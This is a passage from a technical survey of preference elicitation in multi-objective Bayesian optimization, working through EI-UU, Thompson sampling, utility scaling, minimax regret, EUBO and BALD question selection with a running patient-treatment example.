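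Averaging the parameters can also go wrong if utility isn't linear in them. Suppose a patient rejects any treatment whose risk of serious side effects is above some limit, and otherwise values it by its efficacy. The optimizer's belief about the limit is uniform between 10% and 50%. If it assumes the average limit of 30%, it ranks a treatment with an efficacy of 0.6 and a risk of 29% above one with an efficacy of 0.5 and a risk of 12%. But the probability that she would accept the riskier treatment is only 52.5%, compared with 95% for the safer one. If a rejected treatment is worth zero, the riskier one has an expected utility of 0.315 and the safer one 0.475.

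### What a menu is worth

If the patient chooses from a menu at the end, she can use knowledge of her own preferences that the optimizer never acquired. The expected utility of a menu with outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i U(y_i)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[U(y_i)].$$

The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function. The right-hand side is what she would get if the optimizer chose for her.

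In the running example, she chooses A if $w$ is above 0.55, B if it is below 0.45, and C otherwise. She therefore chooses A with probability 0.45, and in those cases it is worth 0.775 on average. The same holds for B. The menu is worth

$$0.45 \times 0.775 + 0.45 \times 0.775 + 0.10 \times 0.55 = 0.7525,$$

compared with 0.55 for C alone. Smaller menus fall in between:

| Menu | Expected utility |
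|---|---|
| C | 0.550 |
| A and C | 0.651 |
| A and B | 0.750 |
| A, B and C | 0.7525 |

C is the best single option, but adding it to A and B raises the menu's value by only 0.0025.

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if some option is best, or tied for best, under every plausible utility function. So uncertainty, however large, matters only if the plausible utility functions disagree about which option is best. If (1, 1) were achievable, the decision-maker would choose it for any $w$, and the optimizer would not need to learn $w$. Similarly, in one of Astudillo and Frazier's experiments, on where to station ambulances, a small group of designs was good under a wide range of utility functions.

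Keeping the uncertainty can also help when more answers are coming, because the optimizer can change its choice in response. Suppose it can ask "A or B?" before it picks a single option, and the decision-maker never makes mistakes. If she says A, the mean of $w$ becomes 0.75, so the optimizer picks A and expects a utility of 0.75. If she says B, it picks B and expects the same utility. One answer therefore raises the expected utility from 0.55 to 0.75, almost as much as offering the full menu does. Offering the full menu after she answers, instead of the option she named, adds only 0.0025. If 10% of her answers are wrong, the option she names has an average utility of 0.70, and the menu adds 0.0525, assuming she chooses from it correctly.

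So the point-estimate approach does well when the decision-maker answers the important questions about her preferences before the optimizer runs the expensive trials. A menu is more valuable when the optimizer has to run them while some of those questions are still unanswered.

Astudillo and Frazier describe a simple way to build a good menu. If the patient's utility function is close to one of $L$ candidates, the optimizer can run a separate search for each candidate and offer her the best treatment from each search. One of these treatments should be nearly the best for her, but the simulator runs must cover all $L$ searches. Their main acquisition function is meant to get most of the benefit from a single search.

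### Expected improvement under utility uncertainty

EI-UU, short for expected improvement under utility uncertainty, is the expected increase in the menu's value from trying one more design. Let $\theta$ again stand for the parameters of the utility function. After $n$ trials, the best utility available to someone with parameters $\theta$ is

$$U_n^*(\theta) = \max_{i \le n} U(f(x_i);\theta).$$

As in ordinary expected improvement, the gain from another design $x$ is the difference or zero, whichever is larger. Averaging over both unknowns gives

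$$\text{EI-UU}_n(x) = \mathbb{E}_n\big[\max\big(0,\; U(f(x);\theta) - U_n^*(\theta)\big)\big].$$

With a single estimate of $\theta$, the optimizer compares each new design with one current best. In EI-UU, the current best depends on $\theta$, because people with different preferences would choose different designs from the same set.

Suppose the optimizer has tried C and already knows the outcomes of A and B. Under the estimate $w = 0.5$, A is worth less than C and its expected improvement is zero. Under the full belief, A improves on C whenever $w$ is above 0.55, so

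$$\text{EI-UU}(A) = \int_{0.55}^{1} (w - 0.55)\,dw = 0.101.$$

By symmetry, B has the same score.

If outcomes are uncertain, the estimate no longer gives A a score of zero, but it can still lead to a different choice. Suppose the Gaussian process predicts (1, 0) for A and (0.55, 0.55) for a new design D, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 on every attribute. The scores are then:

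| Design | Expected improvement with $w = 0.5$ | EI-UU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| D | 0.056 | 0.065 |

With the single estimate, the optimizer tries D because it might turn out slightly better than C for an average decision-maker. With EI-UU, it tries A, which many decision-makers would much prefer to C.

EI-UU is optimal if exactly one trial remains and the decision-maker then chooses from the menu, but it may not be optimal when more trials remain. Suppose an optimizer using EI-UU starts from an empty menu, with two trials and no questions. It tries C first, because C is the best single option, and then A or B. That menu is worth 0.651, whereas a menu of A and B is worth 0.75.

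*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), which helps people find ways to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, relies on a theorem that limits how bad such a step-by-step choice can be. If people choose without error, adding the best option at each step gives a menu worth at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best menu of the same size. In the running example, the step-by-step menu is worth 87% of the best one. The theorem covers options with known outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee this for the patient's optimizer, which has to learn them as it goes.

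#### Computing the score

EI-UU usually has no simple formula, so Astudillo and Frazier estimate it by random sampling:

1. Draw a utility function from the belief about utility.
2. Draw an outcome for the new design from the Gaussian process.
3. Compute the utility of that outcome and subtract the utility of the best design tried so far, both under the utility function from step 1.
4. Replace a negative difference with zero.
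5. Repeat many times and average the results.

In the example with known outcomes, the estimate for A has a standard error of 0.014 with 100 draws and 0.0014 with 10,000.

The optimizer also has to find the design with the highest score, which is faster if it can compute the direction in which a small change to the design would raise the score. For each draw, it takes the gradient of the utility if the design improves on the current best, and zero otherwise. Astudillo and Frazier prove that, under mild conditions, the average of these values over many draws is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of EI-UU. They climb in the estimated direction from several starting points, since a climb can end at a local peak.

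For a weighted sum, $U(y;\theta) = \theta^\top y$, there is a shortcut. Once $\theta$ is fixed, the utility of the new design has a normal distribution, so the usual expected improvement formula applies:

$$\text{EI-UU}_n(x) = \mathbb{E}_n\!\left[\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)\right], \qquad \Delta = \theta^\top \mu_n(x) - U_n^*(\theta), \quad \sigma = \sqrt{\theta^\top K_n(x)\,\theta}.$$

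Here $\mu_n(x)$ and $K_n(x)$ are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the predicted outcome, and the average is only over $\theta$. With 100 sampled weight vectors, the optimizer evaluates the ordinary formula 100 times per design, instead of once as it would with one estimate. The extra computation may still be negligible next to a simulator run that takes hours.

Lin and colleagues extended EI-UU to noisy outcomes, batches of simultaneous trials, and utility functions with a Gaussian process prior. A batch's score is the expected gain from its best design, so near-copies of a good design add little. In the running example, after C, a batch of A and B scores 0.2025, while a batch of A and an exact copy of A scores 0.101. The new score is also an average over random draws.

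Ordinary expected improvement rises with both the predicted value and the uncertainty. Astudillo and Frazier prove a similar result for EI-UU if every plausible utility function is convex and never decreases as an attribute increases. Weighted sums with non-negative weights meet these conditions. But they acknowledge that most utility functions in practice are concave. For example, each extra month of survival may matter less to a patient than the one before. To that patient, a more uncertain outcome can be worth less on average, so more uncertainty may not raise the EI-UU score.

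### Thompson sampling under utility uncertainty

Astudillo and Frazier also propose a method that needs no averaging. For each trial, the optimizer draws one utility function from the belief about utility and one outcome function from the Gaussian process, then tries the design that would be best if both draws were correct. This generalizes Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s that chooses each option with the probability that it is best.

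In the running example with known outcomes, the optimizer draws $w$ uniformly. It picks A if $w$ is above 0.55, B if $w$ is below 0.45, and C otherwise, so the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. It usually tries A or B, each of which suits some decision-makers best, and seldom tries C, the compromise that is best on average.

One could also combine Thompson sampling with a point estimate by drawing only the outcome function and keeping $\hat U$ fixed. The optimizer would then seek the same trade-off between attributes in every trial. With $w$ fixed at 0.5 and known outcomes, it would pick C every time.

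The weakness of Thompson sampling is that it ignores what is already on the menu. After trying A, the optimizer still has a 45% chance of picking A again. If it asks no questions between trials, its menu is worth 0.629 on average after two trials and 0.690 after three, compared with 0.651 and 0.7525 under EI-UU. Exact repeats would be rarer with a continuous range of designs, but the optimizer could still try near-copies. EI-UU also did better in most of Astudillo and Frazier's experiments.

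The computation is manageable. With a few adjustable settings, the optimizer can draw outcomes on a grid of designs and pick the best design. With more settings, a grid is too large, so Astudillo and Frazier use a search algorithm that generates the random outcome function's values only at the designs it visits.

### Putting utility functions on one scale

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) points out that decisions based on averages over utility functions depend on how each function is represented. Expected expected utility is utility averaged first over outcomes and then over utility functions.

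In the running example, multiplying every utility function with $w$ above 0.5 by 10 changes no decision-maker's preferences, even between lotteries. But the average utility of A becomes 3.875 and that of C becomes 3.025, so the optimizer picks A instead of C.

A factor of 10 is artificial, but ordinary conventions can also lead to different choices. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) normalizes the weights in a weighted sum in two ways, so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. The two are equivalent for describing one person's preferences, but they can lead to different choices when an optimizer averages over several possible people. Suppose the decision-maker has said "A over B", so that $w$ is uniform on [0.5, 1], and the optimizer has to choose between A and (0.74, 0.74). If the weights add up to 1,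 A is better, by 0.75 to 0.74. If the same weights are rescaled so that their squares add up to 1, (0.74, 0.74) is better, by 0.922 to 0.916.

The usual remedy is to choose a best and a worst outcome and give each the same utility under every candidate function. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls 1 and 0 the customary values, and *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) also uses them. In the running example, weights that add up to 1 do this automatically, since (0, 0) is always worth 0 and (1, 1) is worth 1. That is a reason to prefer them to weights whose squares add up to 1.

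But someone has to choose the two outcomes. If the best imaginable outcome were (2, 1) instead of (1, 1), the optimizer would divide each utility function by $1 + w$. The average utilities of A, B and C would then be 0.307, 0.386 and 0.381, so it would pick B. The remedy also requires all plausible utility functions to agree on which outcomes are best and worst. They don't if, for instance, different drug concentrations suit different patients.

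Another possibility is to measure utility as the amount of money the person would pay for an outcome. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, note that this requires no further calibration. A monetary measure is natural for renting a car but awkward for cancer treatment, where willingness to pay also reflects wealth.

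The scale matters less for a menu than for a single pick. Multiplying a utility function by a positive factor can change the size of an improvement but not whether there is one. In the example with the factor of 10, once the optimizer has tried C, A has an EI-UU of 1.01 and B still has 0.101, so the optimizer tries A and then B and ends with the full menu. The scale affects the order of the trials, so it could seriously harm the result only if the budget runs out early. Thompson sampling avoids almost all of the problem because it only needs the best design under one sampled utility function, and multiplying that function by 10 doesn't change which design is best. If the likelihood allows for noisy answers, the scale could still affect the belief that the optimizer samples from.

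### Wrong priors and minimax regret

Multiplying some utility functions by 10 has the same effect on EI-UU scores as making those functions 10 times as probable relative to the others. A badly chosen prior can therefore distort a search just as a badly chosen scale can, although the decision-maker's answers gradually correct the prior but not the scale.

A prior that rules out the truth does more damage. Suppose the optimizer's prior comes from earlier patients who all cared more about the first attribute, so $w$ is uniform on [0.5, 1], but the new patient's $w$ is 0.1. Under this prior B is never worth more than 0.5, so its EI-UU is zero once C is on the menu, and the optimizer may never try it. The patient would then end up with C, worth 0.55 to her, instead of B, worth 0.9. Searching under the whole belief doesn't prevent this, because the belief excludes her true $w$. A simple precaution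 is to mix in a broader prior. If the optimizer gives a 5% probability to $w$ being uniform on [0, 1], B has an EI-UU of 0.005 once C is on the menu, so the optimizer will try it if there are enough trials.

Boutilier and colleagues go further and use no prior at all. They keep only the set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions that are consistent with the answers, and judge each option by the most that the decision-maker could lose by accepting it:

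$$\mathrm{MR}(x) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; \max_{x'} \; \big[u(x') - u(x)\big].$$

This is the option's maximum regret, where $u(x)$ is the utility of the option's outcome, which they assume is known. The *minimax regret* rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Before any answers, $w$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case for A is $w = 0$, when B is worth 1 and A is worth 0, so A's maximum regret is 1. B's is also 1. For C, the worst cases are $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, when the best option is worth 1 and C is worth 0.55. Its maximum regret is 0.45, so the rule picks C. If the decision-maker then says "A over B", A's maximum regret falls to 0.05 and the rule picks A. Both choices are the same as under the uniform prior.

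Boutilier and colleagues argue that bounds on utilities are much easier to obtain than a reasonable prior over many users' utility functions, and that a high average is little comfort to someone whose own result is poor. In procurement, clients didn't want to "leave money on the table" even if that was unlikely, and asked for guarantees. Maximum regret gives a guarantee because it is an upper limit on the average loss under any prior over the same set. In the running example, C loses 0.2025 on average under the uniform prior, well below 0.45.

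The standard objection is that the rule is too cautious, because one extreme utility function can determine the choice, however implausible that function is. The rule can also change its choice between two options when a third becomes available, even if it doesn't pick the third, which would seem confused if a decision-maker did it herself. If the only options are A and the balanced outcome (0.45, 0.45), A has a maximum regret of 0.45 and the balanced outcome 0.55, so the rule picks A. Adding B raises A's maximum regret to 1 but leaves the balanced outcome's at 0.55, so the rule switches to the balanced outcome.

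In reply, Boutilier and colleagues point out that the regret measures what the system doesn't know about the user, not how she feels about her options. They add that the caution matters little if questions can quickly reduce the regret. In their simulated car-rental problem, the initial regret was about 18% of the best possible utility, and the two best questioning methods brought it almost to zero within 160 questions on average. That many questions may be acceptable for some applications, but a patient is unlikely to answer them all.

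Minimax regret doesn't solve the scaling problem either. If utility functions with $w$ above 0.5 are multiplied by 10, C's maximum regret rises to 4.5 while A's stays at 1, so the rule picks A.

The criterion also works differently for menus, which Viappiani and Boutilier analyse under both expected utility and regret in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*. With only C on the menu, adding A leaves the maximum regret at 0.45, because someone with $w = 0$ would still miss B. Adding B alone doesn't reduce it either, but adding both reduces it to zero. An optimizer that looked only one trial ahead to reduce maximum regret would therefore gain nothing from trying either one, although each has an EI-UU of 0.101.

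Pairwise comparisons make minimax regret harder to compute. If the optimizer has separate upper and lower bounds on each part of the utility function, it can find the worst case for a pair of options by addition. A comparison instead links many parts of the utility function in one inequality, so Boutilier and colleagues have to solve mixed-integer programs, which combine yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities. They find the worst case for a proposed option, add it as a constraint, and repeat until they find no worse case.

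Their method also assumes that users answer consistently, so a mistaken comparison does the same lasting damage as under the error-free likelihood. Uncertain outcomes add a further difficulty for the patient's optimizer. A normal distribution has no worst case, so the optimizer would have to take the worst case over utility functions while either averaging over outcomes or cutting off the extremes.

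Some methods combine the two approaches. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) keeps a probability distribution over the weights but chooses questions with a minimax regret criterion. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes minimizing the maximum expected regret as a way to use less computation than a fully Bayesian approach. One way to calculate an option's maximum expected regret is to take each rival option, average the loss from not having that rival over the belief, and keep the largest average. In the running example, C scores 0.101 and A and B each score 0.25, so C is again the choice. An extreme utility function counts only in proportion to its probability, but the method again needs a prior.

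## Which pair to ask about, and when

In Astudillo and Frazier's basic method, the optimizer shows the patient a random pair of outcomes from the treatments it has tried. This can waste questions. If one treatment works better, costs less and has milder side effects than the other, her choice is already predictable. The optimizer can choose better pairs by calculating in advance how much each possible answer would improve the treatment she ends up with.

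### The value of a question

Suppose the optimizer can ask one more question and must then pick a single outcome for her from a known set $\mathcal{Y}$ of achievable outcomes. It should pick the one with the highest expected utility. Lin and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected rise in that highest expected utility:

$$V(y_1,y_2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}} \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid \text{answer}]\Big] - \max_{y\in\mathcal{Y}} \mathbb{E}[U(y)].$$

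The outer expectation averages over her two possible answers. This kind of score, called a *knowledge gradient*, is never negative because the optimizer can always keep its original pick.

In the running example, the decision-maker's answer to "A or B?" raises the expected utility of the best pick from 0.55 to 0.75 if she makes no mistakes, so the question is worth 0.20. Knowing $w$ exactly would be worth 0.2025, so this one answer gives nearly all the value of knowing her preferences.

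"A or C?" is worth almost as much. She says A with probability 0.45, and A is then worth 0.775 on average. If she says C, the mean of $w$ falls to 0.275 and the best pick is B, which was not in the question and is worth 0.725. The average is $0.45 \times 0.775 + 0.55 \times 0.725 = 0.7475$, so the question is worth 0.1975.

### EUBO

Computing $V$ directly is slow. For every candidate question, the optimizer has to update the belief for both answers and search for the best outcome under each. Lin and colleagues propose a simpler score, the *expected utility of the best option*, or EUBO:

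$$\mathrm{EUBO}(y_1,y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{U(y_1),\,U(y_2)\}\big].$$

This is the value of a menu with just those two outcomes, and computing it requires only the current belief. The table compares the two scores before the decision-maker has answered any questions.

| Question | EUBO | Expected utility of the best pick after the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.750 | 0.7500 | 0.2000 |
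| A or C | 0.651 | 0.7475 | 0.1975 |
| A or (0.75, 0.75) | 0.781 | 0.6875 | 0.1375 |

Among the questions about A, B and C, "A or B?" has the highest value on both scores. Its lead over "A or C?" is 0.099 under EUBO, but the true lead is 0.0025. EUBO is calculated on the assumption that the decision-maker will receive one of the two outcomes in the question, so it leaves out the benefit of switching to B.

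The last row shows why the optimizer should compute EUBO only for achievable outcomes. The question with the hypothetical outcome (0.75, 0.75) has the highest EUBO but the lowest value, because the decision-maker can't have that outcome.

With this restriction, Lin and colleagues prove that a question with the highest EUBO also has the highest value if answers are error-free. The proof uses an idea from Viappiani and Boutilier. Let $W(y_1,y_2)$ be the expected utility of the best pick after the answer.

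1. If both outcomes are achievable, the optimizer can always give her the one she names, which is worth $\mathrm{EUBO}(y_1,y_2)$ on average. The best pick is at least as good, so $\mathrm{EUBO}(y_1,y_2) \le W(y_1,y_2)$.
2. Take any question, and let $y_1^*$ and $y_2^*$ be the best picks after its two answers. If the optimizer asked her to choose between $y_1^*$ and $y_2^*$ instead, she would always get the better of them. So $W(y_1,y_2) \le \mathrm{EUBO}(y_1^*,y_2^*)$.
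3. If some question had a higher $W$ than the question with the highest EUBO, step 2 would produce a pair with an even higher EUBO, which is a contradiction.

After "A or C?", the best pick is A if the answer is A and B if the answer is C, so step 2 leads to "A or B?". The gain of 0.0025 comes from decision-makers with $w$ between 0.5 and 0.55. They answer C to "A or C?", so the optimizer gives them B, even though they prefer A to B.

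Step 2 also works if the original question is about hypothetical outcomes. So when answers are error-free and only one question remains, no question about hypothetical outcomes can beat the best question about achievable ones.

If the belief about utility is a Gaussian process, EUBO has a simple formula. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ be the expected utilities of the two outcomes, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of $U(y_1)-U(y_2)$, and $z = (\mu_1-\mu_2)/\sigma$. Then

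$$\mathrm{EUBO}(y_1,y_2) = \mu_1\,\Phi(z) + \mu_2\,\Phi(-z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z).$$

This equals $\mu_2$ plus the expected improvement of the first outcome, with the second as the current best. If both utilities have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent, EUBO is 0.56. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.25, because the better outcome is then usually only slightly better. But if the correlated utilities both have mean 0.5, their EUBO is 0.75, so the optimizer would select that pair over the independent one. EUBO is therefore higher for pairs that are promising as well as uncertain.

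Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extend the score and the theorem to questions with more than two options in *qEUBO*. They apply it to preferential Bayesian optimization, where the options are designs. In their test problems, choosing each question took about 7 to 12 seconds on average. They suggest hiding this delay by computing the next question for each possible answer while the decision-maker is thinking.

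### Informative answers that change nothing

Another approach is to ask whatever teaches the optimizer most about the utility function. *Bayesian active learning by disagreement*, or BALD, scores a question by the information its answer is expected to provide. Let $p$ be the probability that a decision-maker with a given utility function chooses the first outcome, and let $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measure, in bits, how unpredictable that choice is. Then

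$$\mathrm{BALD}(y_1,y_2) = h\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(p)\big].$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the part due to her mistakes, from which the optimizer learns nothing. "A or B?" provides 1 bit if answers are error-free and 0.53 bits if 10% are wrong. Two nearly identical treatments score close to zero because she would choose between them mostly at random.

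Suppose the decision-maker has said without error that she prefers A to B, so $w$ is uniform on [0.5, 1]. Asking her to compare A with (0.75, 0.75) halves the interval and provides one bit of information, but A remains the best pick after either answer, so the question adds nothing to expected utility. Asking her to compare A with C provides only 0.47 bits, because she will probably choose A. But if she chooses C, the optimizer switches to C, so the question raises expected utility by 0.0025. BALD picks the first question, and EUBO, restricted to achievable outcomes, picks the second.

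If she then says "A over C", $w$ is above 0.55, and A is best for any such $w$. Further questions could narrow $w$ indefinitely without changing the optimizer's choice, but BALD would still give them positive scores.

The case for BALD is stronger when the optimizer doesn't yet know what is achievable. If a later trial produced the outcome (0.75, 0.75), the answer that was worthless before would be worth 0.0625. Information about $w$ can therefore become useful if $f$ turns out differently than expected. BALD also avoids the scaling problem when answers are error-free, because it depends only on the probabilities of the answers, while EUBO averages utilities. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses both kinds of score, with BALD choosing questions and expected improvement over both unknowns choosing trials.

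### When answers are noisy

With noisy answers, the question with the highest EUBO may no longer be the best one, but Lin and colleagues bound the loss. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the error in each utility as the decision-maker perceives it, under the probit likelihood. Then the question with the highest EUBO is worth at least

$$\max V_0 - \frac{e^{-1/2}}{\sqrt{2}}\,s \;\approx\; \max V_0 - 0.43\,s,$$

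where $\max V_0$ is the value of the best question with error-free answers. Noise can't make a question more valuable, so the loss compared with the best noisy question is also at most $0.43s$.

When she chooses the worse outcome, she loses the difference between the two utilities. The expected loss is limited because she is less likely to make a mistake when the difference is large. It is greatest when the utilities differ by about $1.06s$. She then chooses wrongly 23% of the time and loses $0.24s$ on average, so the constant 0.43 is conservative.

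In the running example, suppose the noise in the utility difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, so $s$ is 0.35. The bound guarantees that "A or B?" is worth at least 0.05. It is actually worth 0.14, compared with 0.20 without noise. If $s$ were above 0.47, the bound would guarantee nothing. Astudillo and colleagues prove a similar bound for the logistic likelihood, with a loss of at most 0.28 times the noise parameter for pairs and 0.60 times for questions with four options.

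Noise removes a larger share of a comparison's value when the two outcomes are similar. Suppose two outcomes have utilities with mean 0 and variance 1, and one of them must be the final pick. If the utilities are independent, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to their difference lowers the value of comparing them from 0.56 to 0.46. If the utilities have a correlation of 0.98, the same noise lowers the value from 0.080 to 0.016. EUBO does not account for this effect, so it overrates comparisons between similar options.

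Wu and Gardner remove the approximation. Since there are only two possible answers, the expected utility of the best pick is

$$P(y_1 \text{ over } y_2)\,\max_{y}\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid y_1 \text{ over } y_2] + P(y_2 \text{ over } y_1)\,\max_{y}\mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid y_2 \text{ over } y_1].$$

The probabilities have a simple formula under the probit likelihood, and the conditional expectations follow from Wu and Gardner's formula for the effect of one answer. The optimizer then searches simultaneously for the two options to show and the best pick after each of the two possible answers. Only this last step is exact, since the belief it starts from is a normal approximation.

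Wu and Gardner tested the method on six standard functions with two to seven adjustable settings. Simulated decision-makers compared designs directly, answering 100 questions after a short initial round. The noise was set so that comparisons among the best 1% of designs were wrong 10% of the time in one set of runs and 30% in the other. In the less noisy runs, the exact method beat EUBO and the other baselines on five of the six functions. It was also competitive in the noisier runs. Ordinary expected improvement, not adjusted for comparisons, was competitive with both EUBO and the exact method.

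The exact method did slightly worse than EUBO in a case study on a two-dimensional test function with error-free answers. After 50 questions, its best design fell short of the optimum by 0.0191, and EUBO's by 0.0182. The exact method's calculation assumed noise that wasn't there, so it avoided comparing similar designs and asked about pairs on either side of the estimated optimum. EUBO compared designs close to the optimum, which worked well because the answers were reliable. The difference is tiny, but it shows that an exact calculation can choose worse questions when its noise model is wrong.

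### When the optimizer doesn't know what is achievable

EUBO requires a set of achievable outcomes, but the patient's optimizer has data from only a few simulator runs. If it selects from every combination of efficacy, side effects and cost within broad limits, its questions will tend to be about excellent treatments that don't exist.

Lin and colleagues use the Gaussian process for $f$ to generate plausible sets of outcomes. Before each question, the optimizer draws a new random outcome function $\tilde f$ from this process and treats its outcomes as achievable. It then finds the pair of designs whose outcomes under $\tilde f$ have the highest EUBO and shows the decision-maker those outcomes. As trials accumulate, the draws become more alike and the questions concentrate on outcomes the simulator can produce.

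They also derive a score for questions asked just before a trial. It measures how good the best tried design will be after the answer and one well-chosen trial. Computing this score can take minutes per question, too long for someone waiting at a screen, so they approximate it by drawing a single set of random errors and applying it to every design. With one attribute, for example, a draw of 1 puts every outcome one standard deviation above its prediction. Tried designs keep their observed outcomes, because their standard deviation is zero. Under this approximation, the best question is again the one with the highest EUBO.

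The alternative is to ask only about observed outcomes. Ungredda and Branke (2023) do this in *When to Elicit Preferences in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* because predicted outcomes may turn out to be unachievable. They also skip any pair in which one outcome dominates the other. Hypothetical outcomes give the optimizer more questions to choose from, and it can ask many in one sitting without waiting for new trials. However, the person may spend time judging an outcome that can't be achieved, or come to want it.

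A hypothetical question can also contain more than two outcomes. In *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy*, Yang, Rehn and colleagues (2025) help developers choose how strongly a machine-learning model should protect the privacy of people in its training data, since more privacy usually means less accuracy. The developer picks a favourite point on a hypothetical curve of privacy against accuracy, and the optimizer uses a knowledge gradient to choose which curve to show.

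If the decision-maker in the running example picked the point $(a, b)$ from a quarter circle running from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and made no mistake, her choice would show that $w$ is exactly $a/(a+b)$. But with only A, B and C available, knowing $w$ exactly would be worth just 0.0025 more than knowing the answer to "A or B?". The extra precision is more useful when there are many designs with slightly different trade-offs.

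### Before, during or after the trials

If the optimizer asks before the trials, it can use the answer to choose which designs to try. Suppose it can predict the outcomes of A and B but still has to try a design before offering it. If it asks "A or B?" first, a single trial gives the decision-maker an expected utility of 0.75. Without the question, it has to try both A and B to give her the same expected utility. If it waits until all the trials are over, it can use her answer only to choose among the designs it has already tried. But if it asks early, it knows less about which trade-offs she will face.

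Ungredda and Branke let the optimizer choose at every step between asking a question and running a trial. Both use the same budget, and each question costs $c_s$ and each trial $c_f$. The optimizer calculates how much the best question and the best trial would each raise the highest expected utility, divides each gain by its cost, and takes the action with the higher ratio. They assume that answers contain no errors and that a single design is recommended at the end.

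Suppose the optimizer has tried A and B and could next try G, a new design equally likely to produce (0.9, 0.9) or (0.3, 0.3). G is currently the best pick, with an expected utility of 0.6. Asking "A or B?" would raise this to 0.75, a gain of 0.15. Trying G would raise it to 0.70, a gain of 0.10, because the optimizer could fall back on A or B if G turned out badly. The optimizer asks first if a question and a trial use equal resources, but tries G first if a question uses twice as much.

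The two actions partly substitute for each other. If G turns out to be (0.9, 0.9), the answer to "A or B?" no longer matters, but if G is (0.3, 0.3), the question becomes worth 0.25. Doing both in either order gives an expected utility of 0.825, but trying G first makes the question unnecessary half the time. With equal costs, Ungredda and Branke's rule does not account for this saving because it evaluates only one step ahead.

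*Single Interaction Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Ungredda, Branke and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that asks the decision-maker just one question, shortly before optimization ends. She picks her favourite outcome from a predicted Pareto front. The optimizer then discards every utility function under which a different point on that front would have been best, and uses the remaining trials to optimize for the others. This might be no more work for her than choosing from the usual menu at the end, but the optimizer can still act on her choice.

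Ungredda and colleagues found that asking too early can make the result worse, probably because the predicted front is still inaccurate. Asking too late leaves few trials to benefit from the answer. The last trials may also concentrate on the wrong region if the assumed form of the utility function is wrong. To reduce this risk, Ungredda and colleagues consider several forms and weight each by how well it explains the decision-maker's choice.

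These schedules account for the burden of answering each question but not of being interrupted repeatedly. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, EUBO did about as well with one round of questions as with several, so one sitting may be enough.

### Convergence and regret

Choosing each question as if it were the last doesn't guarantee that the optimizer will eventually find the best design. Several papers prove such guarantees for preferential Bayesian optimization and the closely related problem of *dueling bandits*. In both, comparisons are evidence about a single unknown function of the design. The patient's optimizer also has to learn $f$ from trials, so these theorems don't directly apply to it.

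Astudillo and colleagues prove that if the list of options is finite and the optimizer always asks about the pair with the highest EUBO, the expected simple regret after $n$ questions shrinks faster than $1/n$. Their technical conditions hold for logistic answers if the difference in utility between any two options lies between two fixed positive bounds. They also hold for ordinary Gaussian process priors if every answer is correct with the same probability, above one half.

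In contrast, they show that a common adaptation of expected improvement can keep failing no matter how many questions it asks. It scores a pair by how much the better option is expected to exceed the current best, so including the current best adds nothing to the score. Suppose a patient knows her present treatment well, and two similar new treatments are either both about 1 better than it (with probability 0.4) or both about 2 worse. Expected improvement keeps comparing the new treatments with each other, so she never learns whether either beats her present one and stays on it. EUBO compares a new treatment with the present one, and a correct answer raises her expected utility by about 0.4.

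Other guarantees concern *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall in utility over all the options compared. This matters more when people have to experience each option, for instance by sitting in a room at each temperature, than when they only read descriptions. A method can find a good final design and still have high cumulative regret. In one simulation in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), EUBO's final design was slightly better than that of the paper's own method, but EUBO's cumulative regret was more than 2.5 times as high.

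In Xu and colleagues' method, the optimizer keeps every utility function that fits the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting one. It then compares the previous design with the design that could beat it by the most under any of these functions. Their analysis covers a continuous range of designs and assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the utility function's complexity, as measured by the kernel, is bounded. For a common smooth kernel, cumulative regret after $T$ comparisons grows at most like $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. This is the same rate as in the earlier example from Ryzhov. With numerical measurements, the usual bound on average regret shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$.

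Xu and colleagues suggest that the gap exists because comparisons contain less information, but newer results suggest that much of the gap came from the methods and proofs. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* gives a guarantee for comparisons that matches the one for Thompson sampling with numerical feedback. The guarantee assumes that the probability of preferring one design over another rises with the difference in utility.

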